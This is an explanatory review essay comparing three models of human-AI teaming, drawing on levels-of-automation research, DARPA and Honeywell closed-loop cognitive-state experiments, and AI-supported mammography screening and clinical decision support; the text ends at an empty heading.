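# Augmented cognition, collaborative autonomy and adaptive interaction: three models of human-AI teaming compared

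## What are the three models, and how can they be compared?

Human-AI teaming is work in which people and AI systems depend on each other to reach a shared goal. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a map and a helmet, but neither has a job of its own that must fit in with the soldier's. For that reason, *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies review of research with military operations in mind, counts such equipment as tools. According to the review, an AI system can belong to a team if it acts with some autonomy and its work and the people's work are interdependent.

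Researchers disagree about what counts as human-AI teaming. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023) mapped the citations among papers on the subject and found five clusters of work, on human variables, task variables, explainability, robots and how an AI's performance affects people's perception of it. It found no consistent definition across them. One strict definition it discusses requires a machine with high agency that communicates its intent and builds a shared picture of the work with its human partners. A looser one requires only that the people and systems have to coordinate to finish the task. The looser definition is better for comparing designs because the strict one excludes simple decision aids. The field has since grown, but *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), which collected 104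 empirical studies, still described the evidence as dispersed across application areas, concepts and research traditions.

### The three models

In augmented cognition, the machine supports a person's perception, memory or judgement, and the person decides. For example, a route planner shows a traffic jam ahead and leaves the driver to pick the road. In a narrower sense, the term refers to systems that detect the person's mental state, such as overload, and change what they present in response.

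In collaborative autonomy, a person and a machine can both act on the task, and the system either blends their inputs or passes control between them. In lane-keeping assistance, for example, the driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel. Such a system needs a rule, which engineers call arbitration, for what happens when the two inputs conflict.

In adaptive interaction, the system keeps a running estimate of the person, called a user model, and adjusts its help, pace or role to fit. For example, a language app might go back to the past tense after the user makes a string of mistakes. Some systems adjust how much of the task the machine does, and designers can let the system make this change (adaptive automation) or leave it to the person (adaptable automation).

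These labels come from different research communities, overlap, and do not form an agreed taxonomy. *Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role* applies the first label broadly, to people working with language models. Its concern is that a better model makes subtler mistakes, which people find harder to catch. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* describes a simulation for studying how to shift tasks between people and machines according to workload, fatigue, trust and authority. The simulation fits all three labels, since considering the operator's workload is typical of augmented cognition, shifting control is typical of collaborative autonomy, and shifting it to suit the operator is adaptive interaction.

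Other publications classify human-AI interaction differently. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) divides it into automation, augmentation and collaboration. Augmentation is close to augmented cognition in the broad sense. Collaboration means a sustained exchange in which each side adjusts to the other's latest contribution, which covers parts of both collaborative autonomy and adaptive interaction. Full automation, in which the person drops out, has no counterpart among the three models. The Partnership on AI's *Human-AI Collaboration Framework & Case Studies* uses 36 questions about the features of a given collaboration. It therefore seems safest to treat the three models as research traditions and to expect that a single product may belong to two of them.

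### Four stages, and a level for each

Comparing the three models requires finer units than their labels. Researchers still use the units set out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. Each stage has a level of automation, which is how much of that stage's work the machine performs or decides, from nothing to everything.

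The idea of levels of automation predates the four stages. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels, from a person doing the whole task to a machine completing it without human intervention. According to Irons and colleagues' summary, the machine's role in between shifts from suggesting options to making the decision, while the person's shifts from deciding to approving or vetoing. The levels also differ in how the machine informs the person.

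When automation is divided into four stages, a system has a separate level for each stage. A bedside monitor reads a patient's pulse and oxygen automatically and does a little analysis (it sounds an alarm below some threshold), but it doesn't choose or give treatment. A pacemaker carries out all four stages without human help. A single number for the monitor would average a very high level of automation at the first stage with none at the last two, and would be almost useless to a designer.

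The stage matters because automation changes what the person still knows. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have three terms for what can go missing:

- **Situation awareness** is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The National Academies take over a 1988 definition by the engineer Mica Endsley that has these same parts. A nurse with good situation awareness sees that a patient's breathing has slowed, understands that the painkiller is the likely cause, and expects trouble if the dose stays where it is.
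- **Out of the loop** describes a person who has stopped following an automated task and cannot readily take it back. Such a person is slower to notice a fault and then slower to understand it. The National Academies put this down to poor monitoring and problems of trust, to weak feedback from the machine, and to the lower engagement of people who have less to do.
- **Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. It can affect someone who is paying attention. A nurse may have the contrary reading on the screen and still go along with the recommended dose.

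According to the National Academies, experiments on levels of automation, many of them simulations, suggest that AI carries the least risk of putting people out of the loop when it helps them understand events, above all by integrating large and varied data, and the most when it completes a whole function, from data to action. Intermediate levels of automation leave people with better situation awareness than full automation does, but generally not enough to solve the problem. Researchers also describe a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results while all goes well, but people come to depend on it, and performance may then be worse when it fails. Irons and colleagues similarly advise designers that automating the gathering and analysis of information, and even the execution of an action, tends to bring more benefit and fewer problems than automating the decision. They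 add that Parasuraman and colleagues recommended low to moderate levels of automation for both decision and action when the stakes are high.

### Authority, boundaries and responsibility

Stages and levels describe who does what, but not who holds power. A fuller comparison also covers who has the final authority to settle a decision when person and machine disagree, who can change how work is divided between them, and who is accountable for the result.

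Who has authority is a separate question from how much the machine does. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman made the clearest argument for separating the two in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He complained that the ten-level scale led designers to believe that every increase in automation must reduce human control, and he drew the two as independent axes. A phone camera automates a great deal, setting its own aperture and focus and correcting for a shaking hand, yet the photographer frames the picture, can touch the screen to move the focus, and decides when to press the button.

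The boundary needs a separate question because the level of automation can change while the system runs. Responsibility also does not always match authority. According to the National Academies, there is general agreement that the human should be in charge of the team, partly because people are legally and morally accountable for their actions and partly because they work better when they are engaged. But a hospital could hold a nurse responsible for a dose that a machine gave before the nurse could step in.

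### One infusion pump, three designs

Shneiderman illustrates his two axes with four designs for a pump that delivers morphine after surgery. A plain drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. A more automated pump chooses doses based on the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors, although no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels. A third pump gives the patient a trigger, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses and a cap on the total over 1 to 4 hours. His preferred design keeps the trigger but adds sensors and machine learning to set a suitable dose, explains the limits to the patient, and reports to a control centre that monitors hundreds of pumps.

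The trigger pump shows why the question of final authority should be considered separately. If the patient presses the trigger during the lockout, the pump gives nothing, so the clinicians who approved the limit have overruled someone who is in pain now. Control is also divided in Shneiderman's preferred pump, where the patient chooses when to ask and the machine sets the amount. The phrase "high human control" rather obscures that division. He concedes that objective measures of control and autonomy still need research.

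Now let a nurse be the human partner, and build the pump according to each model.

In the augmented cognition model, the software collects the patient's breathing rate, oxygen level and self-reported pain scores, plots the trend and recommends a lower rate. The nurse reads the recommendation, looks at the patient and sets the rate. Automation is high for gathering and analysing information, limited to a recommendation for choosing the rate, and absent for setting it. In the narrower sense of augmented cognition, the system would also monitor the nurse and, if it detected overload, might delay a routine reminder until the nurse had finished at another bed.

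Under collaborative autonomy, the pump adjusts the rate by itself within limits a doctor has set, and the nurse can also change it. Somebody must decide in advance what happens when the two conflict, and that decision determines who has final authority. Suppose the nurse turns the rate up while the software is turning it down because it has detected slow breathing. The pump could use the nurse's rate, use the lower of the two rates, or stop and call a doctor.

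As adaptive interaction, the software keeps an estimate of the nurse. For someone new to the ward it displays the reasons for each change and waits for confirmation. For an experienced nurse with six other patients it makes small changes unprompted and lists them afterwards. A pump that lowers the dose because the *patient's* breathing has slowed is not adaptive in this sense, since it is only responding to the task, as a thermostat does. Adaptive interaction is a response to the person who shares the task. (With a trigger pump that person is also the patient, and the distinction gets harder to draw.)

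The table sets out the models in their typical forms. Real systems will often depart from it in a row or two.

| | Augmented cognition | Collaborative autonomy | Adaptive interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Mostly the machine | Both | The machine, which also collects data about the person |
| Analysing it | The machine prepares, the person interprets | Both, sometimes with different conclusions | The machine, which also updates its user model |
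| Choosing | The person, perhaps from suggestions | Either one, or a blend | Varies with the user model |
| Acting | The person, or the machine on the person's order | Both at once, or in turns | Varies with the user model |
| Who has final authority? | The person | Whoever the arbitration rule favours | Usually the person over the task, but often the system over the form of the help |
| Who can move the boundary? | The designer, in advance | Person or machine, by a handover or an override | The system, unless the designer gives the person that choice |
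| Who answers for the result? | Chiefly the person who decided | Open to dispute, since both acted | Open to dispute, since the system's behaviour changes with its user |

### The objection to levels

Half of this yardstick is based on comparing what people do better with what machines do better, an approach that some human-factors researchers reject. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues made such a comparison in 1951, and these comparisons later became known as MABA-MABA, for "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes them as part of a wider programme to make human work more reliable through training, design and automation.

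Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that no refinement of such lists could help, because the lists rest on the assumption that a function can move from person to machine without changing the rest of the job. In practice, they held, automation transforms the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. The nurse with the self-adjusting pump, for example, now has to supervise software and learn where it goes wrong, and may slowly lose the skill of setting a dose. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how to make people and automation get along together. They and other critics have likewise objected that level scales treat people and machines as interchangeable.

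David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who have both built such scales, defended them in 2018. According to the National Academies' summary, they argued that levels give an exact meaning to the vague word "semi-autonomous" and let experimenters vary automation systematically and measure the effects on workload, awareness and performance. They also argued that levels can change during operation, so they don't imply a fixed division of labour, and that a designer has to decide how much to automate in any case.

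The committee regards the criticism as refuted, which seems too strong. Both sides accept that automation changes the job, and Parasuraman and colleagues had themselves written that it "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They disagree about whether knowing the level of automation allows anyone to predict *how* the job changes, and the critics have some evidence on that point.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning revisited a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Only four of the 18 had used participants other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning combined these four with their own experiment, which used licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scope simulator. For the five studies, they list fifteen rank correlations between the level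 of automation and some measure of performance, workload or situation awareness. Twelve are zero. One of the other three is contrary to the usual expectation, because the nuclear operators' situation awareness rose with the level of automation.

There are only five studies, and the nuclear experiment was unpublished when Jamieson and Skraaning wrote. The method also ranks conditions by statistically significant differences, so a zero may only mean that a study was too small to find one. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about that ranking, and they grant that levels may predict well enough in simple work. Still, anyone who wants to apply a laboratory result to an intensive care unit has to show that it holds there.

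They also report practical problems with levels. Several airlines wrote rigid levels into their policies and then dropped them after experience in training and operation, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features independently and in varying combinations. At a petroleum engineers' workshop in 2014, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful for automating drilling, and nobody said yes. In defence of levels, Kaber could cite the car industry, which has adopted its own scale.

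What survives, I think it fair to say of the evidence, is the descriptive use.

A level describes how a designer has divided a function between person and machine, and the description is more accurate when each of the four stages is given its own level. Predicting how well the person and machine will perform together requires testing the particular system with the people who will use it.

### Teammate or tool?

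A second dispute concerns the word "teaming". Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces it to two visions from the early 1960s. In 1960, J.C.R. Licklider hoped that people would think with a computer as they think with a colleague whose competence supplements their own. Two years later, Douglas Engelbart described computers as part of a system for raising human capability, with the person at its centre. Tong argues that engineers who believe they are building a tool will put human control first, while those who believe they are building a partner may put the machine's autonomy and conversational fluency first.

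Shneiderman is the best-known opponent of viewing AI as a partner, and states flatly that computers are not teammates. He thinks designers will make better use of computers' sophisticated algorithms, advanced sensors, rich displays and powerful effectors once they stop imitating a human colleague. He also argues that responsibility is clearer when a person operates a device than when two "partners" share a job. In later work, which the National Academies quote, he added that the image of a perfect teammate may mislead and disappoint users, and he proposed other names, including "supertools" and "active appliances".

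The committee conceded in 2022 that AI systems fell substantially short of what an effective teammate needs, but it still used the word "team". It pointed out that soldiers have long worked with dogs and birds, so a team member need not be human, and that nobody expects a search dog to search as a person would. It also argued that more capable machines need more coordination, and that knowledge about coordination is found in research on teams. In its view, a person and an AI system can form a team without having the same authority or responsibilities. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) takes much the same position, with the AI as a team member and humans as leaders who hold ultimate authority.

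The two sides mostly agree on who should be in charge. They disagree about how the word "teammate" affects designers and users, and the evidence on that is limited. Kargarnovin and colleagues argue that AI should be treated as a genuine teammate rather than a tool, but their review maps existing research and does not test one metaphor against the other. Berretta and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can be more willing to accept an AI when they see it as a teammate. Shneiderman could accept that finding and still object, because people may also accept a system that does not deserve their trust. Researchers could investigate this by giving two groups the same system, described as a teammate to one and a tool to the other, and counting how often each group followed it when it was wrong.

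## How does augmented cognition support a person's thinking?

In its broad sense, augmented cognition is any use of a tool to extend human thought, an idea that comes from Licklider and Engelbart. Before his 1960 paper, Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that most of what he called thinking was preparation for it, such as finding information, calculating, and plotting graphs to compare them. He wanted computers to do that preparation while people set the goals and judged the results. Engelbart's 1962 report defined augmenting human intellect as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and solve it. That definition covers both spreadsheets and software that advises doctors on diagnoses.

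The narrow sense dates from 2001, when research began on computers that adapt to the user's mental state, according to AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, funded the research. *DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment (TIE)* (St. John, Kobus and Morrison, 2003) gives the aim as a tenfold increase in the amount of information a soldier or officer can manage. For example, a command system might give the next task to the operator with the most spare capacity, or switch a message from speech to text because the operator was already listening to something else.

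A spreadsheet helps if its sums are right and the person understands them. An augmented cognition system in the narrow sense also has to assess the person's mental state correctly and make a change that helps at that moment, so it can fail in more ways.

### One radio message, step by step

Engineers call such a system a closed loop, because its output affects the person and the person's new state becomes its next input. *Closing the Loop of an Adaptive System with Cognitive State* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2004) describes the Communications Scheduler, a closed-loop system that Honeywell built for the US Army. The Army planned to send far more information to individual soldiers, and interviews about existing operations had shown that people miss messages in combat. In one raid, a commander did not learn that the plan had changed until another commander grabbed him. He then radioed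 his own troops, who did not respond either.

Suppose a routine status report arrives while a platoon leader is under fire. The loop begins with sensors. Electrodes on his scalp record his brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). Other electrodes record his heartbeat, the electrical response of his skin and the tension in a shoulder muscle, and a camera measures his pupils.

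Software turns these signals into gauges, which are running scores for some aspect of mental state. The engagement gauge, for instance, divides the power of the EEG's fast beta waves by the combined power of its slower alpha and theta waves:

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

Dorneich and colleagues interpret a high score on one gauge as a sign of focused attention. A second gauge estimates arousal from the intervals between heartbeats, and a third combines four signals into a measure of stress.

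A threshold then turns the scores into a yes or a no. *Enabling Improved Performance though a Closed-Loop Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues, 2005) describes a test of a later version, in which the scheduler treated workload as high if any one of the three gauges read high. The researchers chose this lenient rule because a gauge that works on one person may not work on another.

The next step is the mitigation, the change a system makes when it detects overload or inattention. The scheduler could play the message at once after a normal tone, play it after a more insistent tone, show it as text, or hold it until the mission was over. Holding it would make sense for a routine report to someone under fire. Regli, Tremoulet and colleagues, who worked on a different prototype at Lockheed Martin, point out in *Mitigation Strategy Design for Optimal Augmented Cognition Systems* that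 a gauge is useful only if some corrective action can follow. They consider the design of mitigations as essential as the gauges.

If the scheduler plays the message, the system reads two more gauges. One checks for the P300, a brain response to infrequent sounds that matter to the listener. This response weakens when the listener's attention is elsewhere. The other compares the last two seconds of EEG with the previous twenty to detect whether mental load is rising or falling. In the 2005 version, the scheduler treated the message as understood only if both gauges agreed. Otherwise, it could play the message again.

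### Can sensors detect overload?

DARPA tested the gauges before it paid anyone to build a closed-loop system that used them. In March 2003 it brought 11 research groups and their 20 gauges to San Diego for four days. Eight people, five men and three women, played a simulated warship task in which they had to identify aircraft approaching a convoy, warn the threatening ones and shoot down any that ignored the warning. The experimenters varied the load by sending between 6 and 24 aircraft in each 75-second wave, raising the share of ambiguous aircraft from a third to two thirds, and having the players remember spoken messages about the ship's state in half the scenarios.

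Eleven of the 20 gauges tracked at least one of these changes. EEG, blood oxygen measured through the forehead, and pupil size all looked promising. The three arousal gauges, which used heartbeat or skin response, detected none of the changes, although arousal is perhaps the best understood state the groups tried to measure. One possible reason is that the players were busy but not stressed, because mistakes in the game had no serious consequences.

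In *Overview of the DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment*, St. John, Kobus and colleagues also report how many players each gauge worked on. Most gauges worked on some players and not on others. They counted a gauge as working on a player if it had at least a moderate correlation with the number of aircraft. One EEG gauge and the two that used the mouse worked on every player they measured. The pupil gauge worked on 57% of players, and a gauge of how players leaned back in their chairs worked on 14%.

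Another explanation for the mouse result is that more aircraft give the player more things to click on. A gauge that uses mouse clicks may therefore rise with the amount of work on the screen, regardless of the player's mental state. If so, a system could get the same information by counting the aircraft.

The experiment was small, and the researchers completed only 25 of 32 planned sessions. One player stopped because the equipment hurt. The experiment tested only detection, averaged over waves of more than a minute, and the gauges did not change anything on the screen. St. John and colleagues call the results extremely encouraging for such early prototypes, but advise "healthy skepticism" about them, especially the negative ones.

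### What the scheduler gained, and what it cost

Honeywell's two experiments did close the loop. In the first, 12 men aged 18 to 30 with some experience of shooting games led a platoon through a virtual city while fighting enemies and answering radio messages. Each played with the scheduler on and off. When the workload was high, the scheduler improved their understanding of the messages, as measured by questions at the end. It also improved their shooting. The rise in correct responses to messages could have been due to chance (p = 0.14), and the players took longer to reach their objective, partly because a warning tone sometimes made them stop and wait for the message.

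The figures on repeated messages show how well the gauges worked. Of the messages that needed a response, players acknowledged 72.5% the first time they heard them. The scheduler repeated 71.6% of those they missed and 23.7% of those they had already acknowledged. For every 100 such messages, it repeated about 20 that players had missed and 17 that they had acknowledged, so nearly half the repeats may have been unnecessary. Dorneich and colleagues suggest that some of the 17 were justified because players sometimes said "acknowledge" automatically, without taking the message in.

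The second experiment had 14 men, heavier radio traffic, and a few vital orders to stop and hold a position. With the scheduler, players responded correctly to 114 of 143 messages, up from 57, and correctly answered 49 of 84 questions about the situation, up from 22. The average run also lengthened from 469 seconds to 965. Dorneich and colleagues had expected this because players who heard an order to hold would stop for up to three minutes at a time. That explanation seems fair, but it doesn't show how much of the extra eight minutes came from obeying orders and how much from listening. Players' ratings of their workload did not differ significantly.

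Neither experiment measured the harm caused by delaying a message. A report that a street is blocked might be low priority when it arrives and urgent ten minutes later, when the platoon turns into that street. Comparing players who received such a report late with players who received it on time would have measured this harm.

Both experiments compared the scheduler with no aid, so they do not show how much the sensors contributed. A much simpler scheduler could repeat any message that the player had failed to acknowledge. In the first experiment, it would have repeated all the missed messages and none of the others. It would fail when players acknowledged messages automatically, and it would not help with the roughly 30% of messages that needed no response, but nobody would need to wear electrodes. In a review of Honeywell's work, *Iterative Experimental Design to Mature Cognitive State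 Classification Techniques*, Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2007) argue that a system which relies on performance can react only after performance has dropped, whereas sensors might give earlier warning. That possible advantage is a good reason to try sensors and to compare them with the simple scheduler.

Another part of the 2005 study adds to this doubt. Players searched surveillance photos for enemy soldiers, and when the engagement gauge read low, software drew yellow boxes around likely targets. Players with this help reached 85% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for unaided players and 68% for the software alone. The long session was meant to wear down the players' attention, but the unaided group did as well at the end as at the beginning. On average, there was no lapse to detect, so the boxes might have helped as much if they had been on all the time.

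DARPA gave a more confident account in *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress* (Morrison, Kobus and Brown, 2006), which credits Honeywell with a 380% improvement in performance. The 2005 study reports the same figure for a belt that vibrated to guide players through unfamiliar streets. Players wearing the belt walked into 5 ambushes instead of 19. 19 is 380% of 5, but most people would call the change a 74% fall. The other three teams reported gains of 108%, 241% and 642%, but the teams had different tasks and measures of success, so the percentages can't be used to rank them.

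### Why an accurate gauge can still step in at the wrong time

In Honeywell's last test, with soldiers at an Army training site, the software distinguished high from low workload with 83% to 95% accuracy. Whether that is accurate enough for a closed loop depends on how often people are overloaded.

Take a gauge with a sensitivity of 85%, meaning that it detects 85% of the moments when the person is overloaded, and a specificity of 85%, meaning that it correctly stays quiet in 85% of the others. The person is overloaded 10% of the time. In 100 readings there are 10 moments of overload, and the gauge catches 8.5 of them. There are also 90 moments without overload, and it wrongly reports 13.5 of those. The system therefore steps in 22 times, and about 61% of its mitigations come when the person doesn't need them. In general, if p is the share of time the person is overloaded,

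unneeded share = (1 − specificity)(1 − p) / [(1 − specificity)(1 − p) + sensitivity × p]

The table shows how the result changes with the gauge and the situation.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Time overloaded | Needed mitigations per 100 readings | Unneeded mitigations per 100 readings | Unneeded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% each | 10% | 8.5 | 13.5 | 61% |
| 95% each | 10% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% |
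| 85% each | 30% | 25.5 | 10.5 | 29% |
| Three gauges at 85%, any one triggers | 10% | 10.0 | 34.7 | 78% |

The last row applies Honeywell's any-of-three rule and assumes that the gauges' errors are independent. Errors from gauges on the same body probably aren't, which would make the figure less extreme. The rule rarely misses an overload, but it steps in unnecessarily more than three times as often as it helps. The third row shows that a gauge does better where overload is common, so a test built around long firefights will overstate how well a system works when worn all day, as intended.

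Some unneeded mitigations do more harm than others. Repeating a message takes only a few seconds. Withholding a message from someone who had time to hear it leaves them less informed for no benefit, so a designer should require much stronger evidence of overload before withholding a message than before repeating one. Switching help off can also do harm. Dorneich and colleagues kept the vibrating belt on until the player reached safety, because a belt that stopped as soon as his workload fell would have left him lost in an unfamiliar part of the city.

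### Cummings's criticism

In *Technology impedances to augmented cognition* (2010), the engineer Mary Cummings traced the problem back to the signal and argued that the field should put its effort into hardware and signal processing. She wrote that DARPA's approach could not make significant progress or become operational without advances in EEG and similar technologies.

The concern is justified for EEG because the brain's electrical signals are weak, and eye blinks, muscles and mains wiring produce stronger ones that can hide them. A soldier's running, talking and swaying cables add more interference. Dorneich and colleagues concede that the first gauges were not reliable enough for moment-to-moment decisions. By 2007 they had gone from 32 wired electrodes to six wireless ones and from seven computers to a single portable one. They still had to train the software for each person separately,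 and they regularly needed new baselines because a person's signals drift over time.

Even the 83% to 95% accuracy needs careful interpretation, because nobody could measure a soldier's true workload on the training site. Observers judged it instead, or the soldiers did so themselves afterwards, and accuracy there means agreement with those judgements.

Cummings wrote three years after that review and evidently thought much remained to be done. Some of that work has since been done. Engineers have worked on dry electrodes, which need no conductive gel, and some cars now use a camera to check whether the driver is watching the road. Interpreting the signals is harder. For *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from 29 people and blood oxygen in the brain from 24 while they worked on a complex task. They wanted an alternative to the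 usual test of situation awareness, in which the experimenter freezes a simulation and asks questions, because that can't be done in a real flight or battle. As late as 2025, researchers were still studying whether such signals are a valid measure of awareness. Cleaner signals would reduce false triggers, but a comparison with a scheduler that has no sensors would still be missing.

### Is more machine thinking better support?

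The computer scientist Ron Fulbright has proposed a single number for how much a machine augments a person. His augmentation factor divides the cognitive work that the machine does by the cognitive work that the person does:

A+ = machine's work / person's work

Fulbright measures cognitive augmentation as the ratio of the machine's thinking to the person's. The ratio is 0 for someone working alone and exceeds 1 when the machine does more of the thinking than the person. If the person does none, the ratio is undefined, since there is no human thinking to augment. Fulbright expects the ratio to rise as machines improve.

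A+, the ratio of the machine's work to the person's, describes how a pair divides its work. It is an awkward measure of support because it rises whenever the person does less, for good reasons or bad. Suppose a program does 8 units of work on a patient's drug dose and a nurse does 4 units of checking, so A+ is 2. If the nurse gets into the habit of accepting the dose after a glance, her share may fall to 1 unit, and A+ rises to 8. The program has not improved, and a wrong dose is now more likely to reach the patient. A+ also rises when the machine does extra work that nobody needs.

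In Honeywell's 2005 study, one aid helped the platoon leader arrange a medical evacuation by filling in a form with information already on the network. With it, players answered all 98 questions about casualties correctly, compared with 50 without it, and they finished much faster. By any reasonable count the aid did most of the work, so A+ must have been high, and the players were better off for this task. But Dorneich and colleagues noted that a leader who works through an evacuation himself may gain a better picture of his team, and that the form held only the most critical details, so they switched the aid on only under high workload. A+ would measure the work saved but not the loss of understanding. It would be better to count correct answers and missed errors, and to test what the person still knows afterwards.

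### Who decides what the person sees?

Augmented cognition leaves decisions to the person. With the scheduler, the player made every decision he knew about, including choosing the route, giving orders and firing the weapon. But the scheduler chose which messages reached him, when, and in what form. It could hold messages back or delete those it classed as expired or obsolete. Its priority labels reflected someone else's judgement, made before anyone knew what would happen in that street.

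This kind of control is easy to miss because it affects the gathering and analysis of information, where automation usually does the least harm. The platoon leader has final authority, but he cannot override the scheduler when it delays a message he doesn't know exists. Training might make him less prone to automation bias, but it cannot help him notice a report held in a queue.

In Honeywell's final field test the software no longer intervened by itself, and showed the soldiers' mental state to a commander instead. AFCEA describes the purpose as helping commanders to understand the load on their team leaders, so that information for an overloaded leader can go to a second in command or wait. A human being then makes the selection, which is an improvement if the commander knows the mission. The leader may still not learn what he has missed, and his superior now has a continuous reading of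 how well he is coping. (European Union law already restricts a related practice, the use of software to infer emotions at work and in schools.)

A designer could give the user back some control by showing the number of held messages and their senders, with a button to release them. The display would take up a little of the attention the scheduler is meant to protect. An experiment could measure how much of the scheduler's benefit would remain.

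## What happens when doctors decide with AI advice?

In healthcare, augmented cognition usually takes its broad form, in which software offers a finding from a scan or a set of notes and a clinician decides what to do about it. The software does not monitor the clinician's brain waves. The benefit depends on the software's accuracy, when the advice arrives and what the clinician does with it. Kargarnovin and colleagues cite a review of healthcare in which AI often improved clinicians' work, but the pair rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

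### Who decides at each step

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) independently. Difficult cases may then go to a consensus conference or an arbiter, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains. An AI program can join the radiologists as another independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this arrangement in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read the images without seeing the program's result. If the program's risk score passed a preset limit, the examination went to the conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The people at the conference then decided whether to call the woman back for tests.

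In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), an AI program scored each examination from 1 to 10 before anyone read the images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the images, but radiologists still decided whom to recall.

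At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians get advice during the visit from AI Consult, a tool that runs inside the electronic patient record (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who study for three years and then work for a year under supervision. When a clinical officer enters a note, a test order, a diagnosis or a prescription and moves to another field, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The reply takes less than three seconds on average. A green tick signals no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert pops up over the record, and the clinician must acknowledge it before going on. She can then change her decision or keep it.

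| | Independent reader | Sorting by risk | Consultation during a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the clinician form a view? | Before seeing the AI's result | After the AI has scored the images | Usually before the alert, at each stage of the visit |
| What does the software settle? | Whether a case goes to discussion | Whether one or two people read the images | Whether to interrupt |
| What do people decide? | Whether to recall the woman | Whether to recall the woman | Tests, diagnosis and treatment |
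| Who might catch the AI's omission? | Two radiologists | One radiologist, if the score is low | The clinician, who may have seen a green tick |

### Breast screening with fewer readers

The main worry about removing a second reader is that more cancers will be missed. The MASAI trial tested this by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

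*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading with AI. Reading every scan twice takes 200 readings per 100 women, and a 44% cut leaves 112. On that rough count, nearly nine in ten women had a single human reader when AI was used.

A higher detection rate does not rule out missed cancers, so the researchers waited two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the confidence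 interval was just below 1.20, so the result met the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance for calling AI-supported screening no worse.

The same confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

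The clearest gain was in sensitivity, which rose from 73.8% to 80.5% of cancers (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms were no more common with AI. The sensitivity figure needs some care, because it comes from the two rates above:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If AI had found its extra cancers at screening but interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have reached 78.4%. So about two thirds of the improvement reflects extra detection at screening, and about a third reflects fewer cancers appearing later.

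In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the other 1.2 might have surfaced at a later screening, perhaps when they were harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial is good evidence that one radiologist with this program can replace two for most women without a large rise in missed cancers, but weaker evidence that women live longer as a result.

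The result also comes from one version of the software. The study of different versions used past mammograms from Norway to compare the version in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, such an update would send more of these cancers to two readers without any change in clinic policy. It would do little for interval cancers. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of them, so more than half of the women who later had one would have had a single reader.

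### A language model in the clinic

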